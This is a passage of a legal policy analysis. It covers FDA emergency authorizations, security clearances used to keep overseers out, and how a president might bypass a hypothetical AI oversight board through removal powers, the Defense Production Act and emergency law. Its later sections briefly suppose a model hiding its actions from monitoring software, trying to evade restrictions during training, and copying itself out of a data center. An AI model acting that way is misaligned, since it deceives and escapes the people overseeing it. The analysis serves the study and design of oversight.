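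Section 564 did not require the delay. The U.S. Code lets officials authorize unapproved products and does not ban tests that laboratories could otherwise use. The barrier came from the FDA's view that tests for a declared emergency were too important to leave unreviewed. That view had some merit, since the faulty CDC kits showed how much damage an unreliable test could do. In March the FDA let companies sell antibody tests without authorization, and so many proved inaccurate that it tightened the rules in May. But requiring prior authorization for every test was poorly suited to February, when the country had almost no tests.

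### Why the vaccine standard held

The FDA kept its standard for vaccines but authorized convalescent plasma on weak data two days after Trump's deadline. The table compares the main decisions.

| Decision | Who applied | Measurable standard set in advance | Public meeting of outside advisers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydroxychloroquine, March | BARDA, in the health department | No | No | Authorized, revoked after 11 weeks |
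| Hydroxychloroquine, July | Henry Ford, using Hatfill's draft | No, but a large trial had reported | No | Refused |
| Plasma, August | The health department's preparedness office | No | No | Authorized on the eve of the convention |
| Pfizer vaccine, December | Pfizer | Yes, two months' median follow-up | Yes | Authorized after Pfizer met the standard |

The FDA set a numerical standard for vaccines before anyone knew the trial results, so anyone could see whether a company had met it and whether the White House had changed it. For plasma, officials were arguing about whether incomplete data satisfied "may be effective", and an official who gave in to political pressure could describe the decision as a scientific judgment. Hydroxychloroquine in July was closer to the vaccine case. It had no numerical standard, but reauthorizing it would have meant ignoring a large randomized trial.

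The outside advisers helped because their scheduled meeting gave the FDA a routine reason to publish its advice, which ended the standoff before they had met. They did not invent the two-month rule or overrule the White House. For plasma, the most prominent skeptics were NIH officials, who worked in the same department as the FDA under the same secretary. They delayed the authorization but could not make the FDA explain its evidence at a public hearing.

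Differences in career staff seem a less convincing explanation. Marks pushed hard to release the vaccine guidance, but he had also overseen the plasma review and supplied the 35 percent figure. The FDA's reviewers were capable in both cases, and in the vaccine case they also had a clear rule to defend.

The companies' own interests may have mattered just as much. In September, nine vaccine makers promised not to seek authorization until a final-stage trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. They did not want their names on a product that people distrusted. Even if the White House had forced the FDA to drop the two-month rule, it would still have needed a company willing to apply early. For plasma and the first hydroxychloroquine request, the applicant was an office in the health department, so the administration controlled both the applicant and the FDA.

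These factors occurred together, so we cannot tell from four decisions which mattered most. Some of the difference between the two standards was also medically justified, because section 564 requires officials to weigh benefits against risks. Doctors generally considered plasma safe and gave it to sick patients with few other options, whereas the vaccines were for healthy people.

### An agency without legal independence

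The FDA was never legally independent of the people pressing it. Trump could have dismissed Hahn at will, and Section 564 gives the health secretary the power to authorize products, which the FDA uses only because the secretary has delegated it. Trump accurately described how the executive branch worked when he claimed that the vaccine guidance needed White House approval, even though the FDA found a way around that approval.

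Azar could also have taken decisions back. In late August 2020, Senator Ron Johnson told Navarro and Hatfill that Meadows had agreed to ask Azar to issue "whatever approval HHS [the health department] can issue" for hydroxychloroquine. Azar would still have had to conclude that the drug met the statutory criteria, but a court would have been reluctant to review his conclusion. He never issued an approval. Johnson thought this was because nobody in the administration except Trump, Meadows and Navarro wanted to be involved with the drug.

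Azar's department did overrule the FDA on testing that month. It announced that the agency could not require advance review of laboratories' own tests without making a formal rule. The Biden administration withdrew that policy in November 2021.

Hahn concluded from his time in office that "strong consideration needs to be made for the independence of FDA" from the health department. Moving the agency out of the department and giving the section 564 power directly to its commissioner would stop a secretary from reversing the agency's scientific decisions. These changes would not have protected Hahn from Trump or Meadows. Congress would have had to limit the president's power to dismiss the commissioner, and since June 2026 the Supreme Court would probably strike down such a limit.

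## Security clearances as a way to keep overseers out

The FDA's reviewers could read the data in every dispute over COVID-19 treatments, but officials who oversee secret work may not have that access. The usual way to keep a regulator from the information it needs is the security clearance system. The executive branch controls that system, even when the people asking for access are supposed to be checking the executive branch.

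### Clearance, need to know and special access

The rules on classification and clearances come mainly from executive orders, which a president can change without Congress. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, officials classify information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much its disclosure could damage national security.

An official or contractor needs a *security clearance* to read a Top Secret document. A clearance is an agency's finding that the person can be trusted with information at that level, and investigators look at matters such as criminal records, debts and foreign relatives. The person must also have a *need to know*, which means that whoever controls the document agrees the person's work requires it. An analyst with a Top Secret clearance who studies Chinese banks cannot browse files about submarines.

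*Special access programs* further restrict access to the most sensitive projects. A few senior officials, including the defense secretary and the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), can create one if they judge the ordinary rules inadequate. Each program has its own list of people whom officials have "read in", and under the order, they are supposed to keep that list short. Even someone with the highest clearance may not know that the program exists.

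The Justice Department (1988) argued in a court brief that the Constitution itself lets the president classify information, decide who is trustworthy enough to see it, and decide whether a person needs to see a particular item. On that view, officials can deny an overseer access at any of these three steps. A refusal based on need to know is probably the easiest to defend, because officials don't have to call the overseer untrustworthy.

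### Department of the Navy v. Egan

The executive's main authority for this claim is a case about Thomas Egan, a laborer who started work in 1981 at a naval facility in Bremerton, Washington, that serviced nuclear-armed Trident submarines. The Navy later denied him a clearance because of convictions for assault and illegal gun possession, two older gun convictions he had not disclosed, and past drinking problems. Every job at the facility was sensitive, so the Navy dismissed him.

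Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent agency that reviews dismissals of federal employees. The board concluded that it could not decide whether the Navy was right to deny him a clearance, but an appeals court disagreed. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court sided with the board 5–3, ruling that it could check whether the Navy had denied the clearance, whether the job required one and whether the Navy had followed the proper procedure, but could not review the Navy's reasons.

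Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that the president's authority over secrets comes mainly from his role as commander in chief and exists without any grant from Congress. A clearance is a prediction about how someone will behave, and Blackmun thought an "outside nonexpert body" could not reasonably second-guess it. He added that nobody has a "right" to a clearance. He also relied on the civil service statute, which let the board review dismissals and suspensions but did not mention clearances.

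Presidents' lawyers have cited *Egan* ever since as proof of a nearly unlimited power over secrets. Louis Fisher, a constitutional specialist at the Law Library of Congress, objected in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan* (2009) that the case was originally about what Congress had intended in a statute, and that the Court's remarks on presidential power misled lower courts. He had reviewed more than 180 decisions that discussed the case, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2009).

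Fisher is right about the question the Court had to answer. But Blackmun put the president's constitutional authority first and said the statute only "fortified" his conclusion, so lower courts had a basis in the opinion for reading it broadly. The best argument for limiting *Egan* is Blackmun's statement that courts hesitate to intrude on national security matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". Congress had provided nothing specific in Egan's case, so the decision leaves open what would happen if a statute gave an overseer a right of access.

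Since then, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., has been willing to decide whether an agency used an unlawful procedure to reach a clearance decision, but not whether the agency was right to distrust someone, even if that person claims that the decision violated the Constitution.

### The ethics inquiry that could not start

The clearest precedent for using this power against an overseer dates from 2006. In December 2005, the New York Times revealed that the National Security Agency had been intercepting Americans' international calls and emails without the warrants that a 1978 statute appeared to require. Several House Democrats asked whether Justice Department lawyers had acted properly in approving the program. The request went to the department's Office of Professional Responsibility, which investigates misconduct by department lawyers, and its head, H. Marshall Jarrett, opened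 an inquiry in January 2006.

Jarrett's investigators needed security clearances for the program before they could examine the legal advice. He requested the clearances repeatedly, but on May 9 the department told him it would not grant them, and he closed the inquiry without having made real progress.

In July, Attorney General Alberto Gonzales told the Senate Judiciary Committee that President George W. Bush had made the decision himself. The administration said that such a sensitive program required a strict limit on the number of people who knew about it. This concern is legitimate in general, but Jarrett's memos to his superiors made it hard to accept here. The department had promptly given the same access to a large team of lawyers and agents investigating who had leaked the program. Jarrett also wrote that in the office's 31 years, nobody had ever prevented it from pursuing an investigation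 before. Gonzales had been White House counsel when Bush started the program, so a full inquiry might have examined his own conduct.

The department's inspector general announced a separate review in November 2006, after Democrats had won control of Congress, and his staff did receive access. Jarrett's office did not get its clearances until November 2007, days after Michael Mukasey became attorney general. It reopened the inquiry that month, 18 months after Jarrett had closed it.

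A 2009 joint report by five inspectors general found that a single Justice Department lawyer, John Yoo, wrote the legal opinions supporting the President's Surveillance Program in its first years. Because of the program's secrecy, few of his colleagues had the access needed to check his work. When later officials read the opinions, they found serious legal and factual flaws.

Bush did not need to declare an emergency, abolish the office or dispute its authority to investigate. Jarrett had no practical way to challenge him in court, because his office was part of the department that had refused him. A separate board with its own statute would have a better chance of suing, but it might still lose under *Egan*.

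### The revocations of 2025

President Trump went further in 2025 by withdrawing clearances that people already held. On his first day back in office, he revoked those of about 50 former officials. Most of them had signed a 2020 letter suggesting that Russia might be behind the release of emails from Hunter Biden's laptop. In August, DNI Tulsi Gabbard announced that she had revoked the clearances of 37 more current and former officials.

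On March 22, 2025, Trump had also told agencies to revoke any clearances held by a list of people whose access was "no longer in the national interest". According to the ACLU of the District of Columbia's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026), the list included Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Hillary Clinton, Liz Cheney, Antony Blinken and New York's attorney general, Letitia James.

Other orders punished law firms that had represented Trump's opponents or hired lawyers who had investigated him. Bloomberg Government's *Trump-Targeted Law Firms Seek to Extend Win Streak in DC Appeal* reports that the orders against Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey threatened their lawyers' clearances, their access to government buildings and their clients' government contracts. All four firms sued, and a different judge struck down each order.

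Losing a clearance matters less to a retired official than to an inspector. But an oversight board would often want to hire former officials as experts, and an engineer who wanted to report a danger inside a classified AI program would need a lawyer cleared to hear the details. Mark Zaid, a lawyer who does this kind of work, was on the March list.

### Mark Zaid's case

Zaid had held a clearance for more than two decades. In 2019 he represented the intelligence official whose complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine's president led to Trump's first impeachment. Trump showed Zaid's photograph at a rally and called him a "sleazeball". After the March memorandum, three agencies told Zaid that he had lost his access, even to documents he had filed himself for current clients. None of the agencies assessed him individually or gave him a chance to respond.

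On December 23, 2025, in *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*, Judge Amir Ali of the federal district court in Washington blocked the revocation of Zaid's security clearance. Ali accepted that he could not decide whether Zaid was trustworthy, but no agency had made that judgment, so he had none to defer to. Zaid challenged the government's refusal to give him the procedure others received, and its reason for refusing. The government barely disputed that the reason was his work for clients who opposed it.

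Earlier executive orders entitled anyone facing revocation to written reasons and a chance to respond. The government argued that Trump's memorandum superseded them. Ali pointed out that the memorandum required agencies to act "consistent with existing law", which included those orders. A president could avoid this defeat by amending the orders first, though Zaid would still have his constitutional claims.

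Ali's injunction was also narrow. It barred agencies from enforcing the March memorandum against Zaid but let them revoke his clearance for independent reasons through the normal process. Foretek (2026) reported in *DOJ To Appeal Reinstatement Of Clearance For Mark Zaid* that the government would obey the injunction while it appealed but left open the possibility of trying again on new grounds. If security staff conducted an ordinary review and recorded a plausible reason, a court would have much less to examine.

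On March 2, 2026, the Justice Department told the court that it would drop its appeal against the law firms, then reversed course within 24 hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Fights to Revive Big Law Orders After Reversal*. The D.C. Circuit heard both the firms' case and Zaid's on May 14.

The government's lawyer, Abhishek Kambli, argued that a president could revoke a clearance because of someone's race or religion, or because the person refused to pay a $1 million bribe, and that no court could review the decision (Foretek 2026, *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*). Judge Cornelia Pillard, who later wrote the Campbell power plant ruling, asked whether a Democratic president could revoke the clearance of every lawyer who represented Republicans. Kambli agreed that courts could not review that either (Law&Crime, *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense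 of law firm executive orders*). He said the remedies were impeachment, elections and new legislation.

Law&Crime's *Whistleblower attorney targeted by Trump appears before DC Circuit* reports that Zaid's lawyer, Abbe Lowell, told the judges the usual sequence had been reversed. Lowell said that an agency normally starts a review and may eventually involve the president, but that in this case the president had announced the result and agencies had carried it out.

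The court had apparently still not ruled on November 19, when Paul Clement, who represents the firms, discussed what might follow a divided opinion (Simson, 2026, *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court*). A victory for Zaid would confirm that a president cannot use clearances for open retaliation. It would help an oversight board less, because Zaid is asking for a fair procedure, while a board's inspectors would need access to a particular program. An official could follow every procedure and still decide that the inspectors had no need to know.

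### Members of Congress and judges

Members of Congress and federal judges do not need security clearances because their offices give them access to classified information. The president therefore cannot disqualify a hostile senator by revoking a clearance. But most congressional staff and law clerks who handle classified material do need one, and the executive has considerable control over what it tells members of Congress and how many of them it tells.

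A statute lets the president limit notice of covert action in extraordinary circumstances to eight people: the party leaders in each house and the senior members of the two intelligence committees. The defense secretary can waive the normal reports on some special access programs, so that only the senior members of the defense committees hear about them.

The Bush administration confined its early briefings on the surveillance program to a similarly small group. In July 2003 Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter of concern. He wrote that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not evaluate the program because the secrecy rules kept him from consulting anyone who was. He kept a copy in a sealed envelope. A senator who received a similar briefing on an AI training run would probably find it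 even harder to evaluate, since even specialists disagree about what test results mean.

Judges see only what a case brings before them, and the government can invoke the *state secrets privilege* to keep evidence out of a lawsuit. Doing so sometimes ends the lawsuit. Even on the special court that approves intelligence wiretaps, only the presiding judge knew about Bush's program for about four years.

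### A board with its powers intact

The president controls security clearances under the Constitution and standing executive orders, and can use this power without declaring an emergency that Congress could vote to end. Officials can refuse access in a private letter or leave the request unanswered.

Suppose the Pentagon and an American developer began training a very capable model in a special access program. The model board would keep its legal powers over the training run, but guards could turn away any inspector the Pentagon had not given access to the program. The developer's engineers could not help, because telling an unauthorized person about classified work can be a crime.

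The board could order a halt anyway, but courts normally expect an agency to support its decisions with evidence, and the board would have almost none. The developer could ask a judge to set the order aside as arbitrary. Denying clearances would be less effective against the board's licensing power. If the developer could not lawfully train the model without a license, the board could refuse one until it had seen enough evidence. The president would then have to claim that the program needed no license or override the board openly, and the board could challenge either step.

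Officials could also exclude only some of the board's members. If they shared the classified material with only the chair and one sympathetic member, the White House could truthfully announce that it had briefed the board, but the other members would have to vote on a summary they could not check.

There are good reasons to limit access to an advanced model. Every additional inspector is a possible target for foreign spies, and someone who copies a model's weights has stolen the whole product. An agency may also have good reason to refuse a particular inspector. It is much harder to justify refusing every inspector an institution proposes, as happened to Jarrett's office, especially if the developer's own contractors have access.

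### Which facts about an AI program could be secret

The executive order on classification covers only information that the government produces, owns or controls. Nuclear weapons are the main exception, because a statute makes information about their design secret no matter who produces it. Congress has passed nothing similar for AI. The weights of a model that a company trains with its own money for its own customers would therefore normally fall outside the order, unless the company works under a classified contract or trains the model on classified data.

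| What an overseer needs | What it would show | When the government could classify it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | How the model behaves in the overseer's own tests | If the company made them under a classified contract or with classified data |
| Test results | Whether the model can assist a cyberattack or evade controls | If a government agency ran the tests, even on a commercial model |
| Training logs | How much computing the run used and what went wrong during it | If the run belonged to a classified program |
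| Data center records | Where the run took place and how large it could be | If they described a secret government site or project |

Test results are the most vulnerable to being withheld through classification, because the government can classify its own findings even about a product that anyone can buy. Under the executive order of June 2026, the National Security Agency already uses a classified test to decide which commercial models are "covered". The model board could partly make up for losing those results by testing the commercial models itself.

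Training logs would be harder to replace. They might record that a model tried to get around its restrictions halfway through training, and tests of the finished model might never reproduce that behavior. A data center's size is easier to estimate from outside because satellites can photograph the building and its power supply, but the photographs don't show what the computers are doing.

Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information to hide violations of the law or mistakes, or to prevent embarrassment. People with authorized access can challenge a classification they think is improper. An excluded overseer cannot easily challenge the classification of a document they don't know exists.

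### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump put the DNI, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new group to coordinate federal policy on AI, which Trump prefers to call "super intelligence". He named three other leaders of this Super Intelligence Force: FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and Office of Personnel Management director Scott Kupor. According to Trump's post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), they report to Trump and his chief of staff. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) adds that the group has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities, so it is due around the beginning of February 2027.

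Clayton's other job gives him considerable influence over clearances. The DNI is the government's *security executive agent*, who sets common standards for deciding who may hold a clearance. Agencies across the government apply a 2017 directive from the DNI's office, which Ali cited in Zaid's case. Agencies usually decide individual cases, but Gabbard announced in March 2025 that she had revoked clearances herself, including Zaid's. Kupor's office sets related standards for judging whether people are suitable for federal employment.

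Trump may have chosen Clayton for reasons unrelated to clearances. His announcement does not mention them, and it gives the group no power to license models or classify a company's work. Clayton had called AI a "national security issue" in September and argued against pausing its development, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). But if Congress created the model board under the present arrangement, its inspectors would need clearances under standards set by the official who also led the president's AI policy.

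## How an emergency declaration could displace an AGI oversight board

Denying clearances can keep evidence from a board, but it does not cancel a halt the board has already ordered. To restart the training run, a president would have to get the board to change its decision or find a legal power that overrides it. Suppose the hypothetical board, which can license, inspect, halt and report, has five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms for fixed terms. Three members must be present for the board to act, and a halted run may resume only when the board finds that the danger has passed.

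### Real proposals for such a body

The closest real proposal to an AGI oversight board is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Under the bill, companies would need government authorization to develop the most advanced models, according to the Tom's Guide article *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Officials could inspect models before release and order dangerous ones disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled. But these powers would belong to a new cabinet department, whose head the president could dismiss at will.

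Other bills also put the regulator inside the executive branch. The *FRONTIER Act*, which U.S. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would license private organizations to assess the largest developers' safety measures. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, says the bill also includes an emergency authority.

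Senator Mark Warner's bill would create an AI Risk Board within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Developers would have to give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before release, or pay at least $100,000 a day while the model remained available (PolicyRisk, *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*). In September, Senate negotiators were also discussing a power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

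The model board is formally more independent than the cabinet department or the under secretary, so any method of displacing it would probably work against them too.

### The rulings of June 29, 2026

Congress could protect the board's members from being removed without cause, but a court would probably strike that protection down. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without claiming any of the causes the statute required. Slaughter won in the lower courts, but in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) six Supreme Court justices ruled for Trump and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld the FTC's removal protection.

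Chief Justice Roberts began with the Constitution's grant of executive power to a single president. He reasoned that because a president cannot carry out all the laws alone, he must be able to dismiss the people who do it for him, and that voters then know whom to blame. Slaughter argued that Congress had relied on the old rule when it designed agencies. Roberts answered that agencies protected from the president still face political pressure and often become more obedient to Congress. Justice Sotomayor objected in dissent that the framers never settled the question and that Congress had been creating such agencies since 1887.

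Roberts explained that the FTC has executive power because it writes binding rules, investigates companies, judges cases against them and sues in federal court, though he did not define executive power completely. The model board would license private companies and order them to stop training, so the president could almost certainly dismiss its members too. A body that only gathered information for Congress would have a better claim to protection from dismissal, because the Court distinguished powers "of an investigative and informative nature" from enforcement.

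If the Court struck down the members' protection from removal, the board would still exist. In earlier cases the Court removed the invalid clause and left the rest of the statute in force. The board would keep its power to order a halt, but the president could dismiss any member who voted for one.

In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court kept an exception for the Federal Reserve. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over an allegation that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that five justices upheld the governors' protection because the Federal Reserve follows the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States. Congress created the First Bank in 1791, and private stockholders, not the president, controlled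 its directors. The Court ruled that Cook was entitled to notice and a hearing, and that judges could keep her in office while she sued. It did not decide whether Trump had sufficient cause to dismiss her.

An AI board would have trouble using this exception. The Court relied on the central bank's history as well as the benefits of independence, and no founding-era institution licensed dangerous technology. The board's supporters could argue that AI safety needs protection from election-year politics as much as interest rates do, but that argument addresses only the benefits. Justice Barrett, who dissented in *Cook*, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings, so the Court seems unlikely to widen the exception soon.

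### What an emergency adds to the power to dismiss

A president may not need an emergency power if some of the board's members already support him. When Trump dismissed the two Democrats at the FTC, he left Republicans in control of a commission that could still act.

Dismissing members is less useful against a halt that all five supported. The halt stays in force after they leave, and if the president dismisses them all, nobody can lift it until the Senate confirms three replacements. That can take months, and the general statute on acting officials does not cover the members of most independent boards. The Senate that meets in January 2027, with a Democratic majority, could refuse to confirm anyone. The Congressional Research Service notes that a quorum rule gives the Senate this kind of control over an agency. The president can issue a DPA order without a Senate vote.

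Replacement members would also have to follow the board's procedures. To lift the halt, they would need to consider the inspectors' evidence, explain why the danger had passed and defend that explanation in court. The Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to impose such general procedural rules. A president using an emergency statute could argue that these duties bind the board but not him.

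A friendly board could lift the halt, but it could not protect the developer from lawsuits by people the model later harmed. Section 707 of the Defense Production Act (DPA) offers some protection if the developer acted under a DPA order.

Still, overriding the board is legally riskier than replacing its members. New members who followed the rules would be using a power that Congress clearly gave the board, while a president who overrode it would be relying on an old supply law for something the law does not mention. A president with time and a cooperative Senate would do better to replace the members.

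### The board halts a run and the president orders it to continue

Suppose a developer has three weeks left in a large training run when the board's inspectors discover that the model has been hiding some of its actions from the company's monitoring software.

1. On Monday, the board orders the developer to halt the run.
2. On Tuesday, the president declares a national emergency, saying that a foreign rival is about to complete a similar model.
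3. On Wednesday, the defense secretary places a top-priority DPA order for the finished model and tells the developer to continue training.
4. On Thursday, the developer resumes. It tells the board that section 707 protects it from fines.
5. On Friday, the board asks a federal judge to enforce the halt.

The president could issue the DPA order without the declaration, which would mainly make the order look more urgent. No court has ruled on an order like this one, so the assessment that follows is inferred from the statutes and from cases about other industries.

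### Can the DPA reach a training run?

Title I deals with contracts, so the president could not use it to command a company to keep training a model for its own customers. The defense secretary in the example therefore buys the finished model. The government could then describe training as the work needed to fill the order, just as machining metal is part of making a missile.

A judge would be unlikely to reject the claim that the model serves national defense. Grabow complains that administrations of both parties have relied on an "ever-expanding definition" of the term. On October 22, 2026, Trump determined that oil production and refining were essential to national defense, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*.

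The developer could object that a half-trained model is not a product it supplies. Nobody knows exactly what the finished model will be able to do, which makes it unlike a missile part with a blueprint. The objection is weaker if the developer regularly sells each new model to the Pentagon. The government would then be asking for the next version of something it already buys, and a court might well accept that Title I covers it.

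Officials can also threaten to use the DPA even when they lack a good legal argument for doing so. In November 2026, The Washington Post reported that Pentagon leaders had considered using the act to pressure the chip company Nvidia into reinstating Jensen Huang as chief executive. The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* notes that the law does not let a president make personnel changes at a private company. But according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*, one administration official said the government could have forced Nvidia to move more production to military projects. A Pentagon official denied that the conversations had taken place, and it is unclear whether anyone threatened Nvidia. A developer that depends on government contracts might resume training after a similar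 warning, without waiting for a formal order.

### Does a DPA order override the halt?

The president's case is weakest under Title I of the Defense Production Act, which lets a defense contract take priority over "any other contract or order". The government might claim that the board's halt is such an order, but in context "order" plainly means a purchase order. A priority order requires a supplier to serve one customer before others, which does not help if the supplier may not lawfully do the work.

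Title I also applies to companies that the president finds "capable" of performing the contract. A developer without legal permission to train is arguably not capable, though the government would answer that the statute leaves the finding to the president. Commerce Department regulations require a supplier to reject a rated order that it cannot fill by the delivery date.

The government's best argument probably comes from section 707. Because the section protects companies from "penalties" as well as claims by disappointed customers, the government could argue that Congress expected obeying a DPA order would sometimes mean breaking another law. That is a fair reading, but protecting a company from punishment does not give it permission to break the other law. A court could excuse the developer from fines for past training and still order it to stop any further training.

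Congress has also written explicit overrides when it wanted them, as it did for radio rules in section 706(c). Title I of the DPA contains no such override for safety regulators.

Courts usually apply a specific statute in preference to a general one. The board's statute would specify who may restart a halted run and what findings that requires, while the DPA covers almost every industry and does not mention AI. Justice Kagan reasoned similarly in the tariff case, refusing to let a general power to "regulate" imports override the limits in the tariff laws.

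The president would claim to be acting with Congress's authorization, the first category in Justice Jackson's Youngstown concurrence. But if a judge decided that the Defense Production Act did not override the board's halt, the president's order would fall into the third category, action against the will of Congress, and the emergency declaration could not make it lawful.

The result could change with the wording of the board's statute. The U.S. House of Representatives bill, for example, excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. If the model board's statute included the same exclusion, the developer could argue that its training had become government activity on Wednesday and no longer fell under the board's authority. The board would answer that a private company filling a government order is still a private company, but it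 would have to win that argument first.

### How much does section 707 protect the developer?

Section 707 would give the developer a strong defense against daily fines like those in Warner's bill. The defense would apply even if the developer already wanted to continue or had asked officials for the order, because section 707 does not exclude companies that wanted the orders they received.

The defense covers only acts that result from complying with the order. If the Pentagon ordered a model for military use and the developer also trained a version for the public, the defense would not cover the public version. The section also covers orders that a court "thereafter" declares invalid, which suggests that the protection ends once a judge has ruled. A company that kept training after the ruling would be relying on an order it knew to be unlawful.

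The board's other sanctions matter more. The Sanders and Casar bill would let the government withdraw a company's authorization to operate, confiscate assets and seek prison sentences of up to 20 years for some violations. Section 707 would probably protect the developer from prison and confiscation, since both are penalties in the ordinary sense. It is less likely to stop the government from withdrawing authorization for future work. The developer might finish this run without a fine but lose permission to begin the next one, at least until the president replaced the board's members.

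An unwilling developer could instead obey the halt, refuse the DPA order and ask a court to set the order aside. If it lost, the risk of prison for its managers would matter more than the DPA's small fine. The override therefore works much better with a developer that wants to continue.

### Would a court stop it in time?

The board's strong legal arguments would help little if the training run finished before a judge heard them. In 1952, a district judge blocked Truman's seizure of the steel mills three weeks after it began. An appeals court suspended that ruling the next day, and the government kept the mills until the Supreme Court decided the case in June. A similar schedule would give the developer time to finish its three-week training run.

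Courts can be faster. Lisa Cook obtained an injunction 15 days after Trump tried to dismiss her, and the judge in the TikTok case blocked the app-store ban hours before it was due to take effect. The model board could ask for a temporary restraining order within a day or two. The judge would have to weigh a danger described by inspectors against the president's claim, perhaps backed by classified evidence, that a pause would help an enemy. Judges tend to give such claims a lot of weight. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted restrictions on Navy sonar exercises because it thought the public interest in realistic training for sailors outweighed the possible harm to whales.

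The board might not be able to bring the case. The Justice Department represents most federal agencies in court, and it would be defending the president. Even if the board's statute let it hire its own lawyers, the president could dismiss the members who had voted to sue, and their replacements could drop the case. The dismissed members would probably not get their seats back in time. In *Trump v. Wilcox* (2025), the Court let the president keep two dismissed officials out of office during their lawsuits because it saw a greater risk in letting them keep exercising executive power.

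Outsiders who sued would first have to show that the order injured them. A person who feared that the model might escape would struggle to do so, since courts require an injury that has happened or is about to happen. A rival developer that had to obey its own halt might do better, because it could point to lost business. An unwilling developer would have the clearest claim, but the developer in this example is willing to continue.

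A late ruling could still be useful, because a judge could forbid the developer to release the finished model or order it to lock away the weights. Either order would address most of the dangers a release would pose to the public, but not the danger from a model that had copied itself out of the data center during the last week of training.

The president would probably lose the legal argument but might still get the model. That would require a willing developer, a nearly complete training run, and nobody else with a strong right to sue. If six months of training remained, the board would have a much better chance of stopping the president.

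### The board permits a release and the president blocks it

Suppose the board has tested a finished model and licensed its release, but the president thinks foreign armies will use it. The June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic show roughly what could happen.

The president could declare an emergency over the foreign threat and use IEEPA to prohibit the developer from giving foreigners access. The president could also leave the matter to the Commerce Department, which can send an is-informed letter without an emergency declaration.

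The president's legal position is considerably stronger when ordering a developer to delay a release the board has licensed than when ordering it to continue despite a halt. A developer cannot obey both a halt and an order to continue, but a license only means that the board does not object. A company can hold a valid license from one agency and still need permission from another, and it breaks neither law by delaying its release. A judge would therefore have no conflict to resolve unless Congress had made the board's license the only permission a developer needed.

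IEEPA still does not let the president block a release to Americans just because he thinks the model is dangerous. If the developer could reliably check nationality, it could offer the model only to Americans. It could also raise the arguments about informational materials and remote access.

The president would probably have to act through the board to block the release at home as well. He could dismiss members until a new majority agreed to withdraw the license. The Administrative Procedure Act usually requires an agency to warn a license holder and give it a chance to comply before withdrawing a license, but the agency can skip these steps when public health or safety requires it. The new members would have to explain what had changed since the board's tests, and the developer could challenge their reasons.

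The developer would also probably sue almost immediately, because it would lose money every day and could show a court exactly how much. A company may still prefer to negotiate, as Anthropic did in June while one of its customers sued. If the president instead orders a willing developer to continue training, his legal argument is weaker, but there may be nobody who can sue.

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in the autumn of 2026 would give this decision to a judge. The Commerce Department would have to present its evidence to the federal district court in Washington, and no other department, agency or officer could order a developer to stop releasing a model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. The bill might not have prevented the June letter, because that letter came from the Commerce Department itself and required an export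 license instead of ordering Anthropic to withdraw the models.

### The board's powers and the ways round them

The table lists the main legal obstacle to each way a president could bypass each of the board's powers. The entries are inferences about a hypothetical statute, and some of the obstacles are weak.

| Board's power | Suspension | Substitution | Pressure | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
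| Licensing training runs | No present statute lets a president waive an AI license, so Congress would have to add one | The DPA ranks contracts and does not expressly waive licenses | New members must give reasons that a court can review | The board can refuse a license until it sees the evidence |
| Inspecting developers | No present statute lets a president set aside the board's right to inspect | The DPA lets other officials inspect too, but does not cancel the board's right | If the statute requires inspections, new members must carry them out | Weak: *Egan* favors the president unless Congress has specifically given inspectors access |
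| Ordering a halt | No present statute lets a president lift a halt | The specific rules on restarting a run should prevail over the general DPA, which puts an override in Jackson's third category | New members can lift the halt only after finding that the danger has passed | Weak: the halt stays in force, but a court may set it aside for lack of evidence |
| Reporting to Congress | Only a new statute can end the duty to report | No emergency statute lets another official's report replace the board's | The duty binds new members, though Congress may have to enforce it | Members of Congress need no clearance, but the president can limit what the board learns and how many members it may tell |

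## Whether a fast AI crisis justifies bypassing a board

A president who ordered a halted training run to continue would probably be acting unlawfully, but the order might still be the right decision. Congress cannot foresee every emergency, and a danger that spreads at the speed of software could make a careful procedure look absurd. The argument for letting the president act anyway needs four premises:

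1. An AI crisis can do its damage before a board reaches a decision.
2. The president can decide faster than the board.
3. Waiting for the board would do more harm than a hasty mistake.
4. The bypass ends when the crisis does.

### What took the time in July 2026

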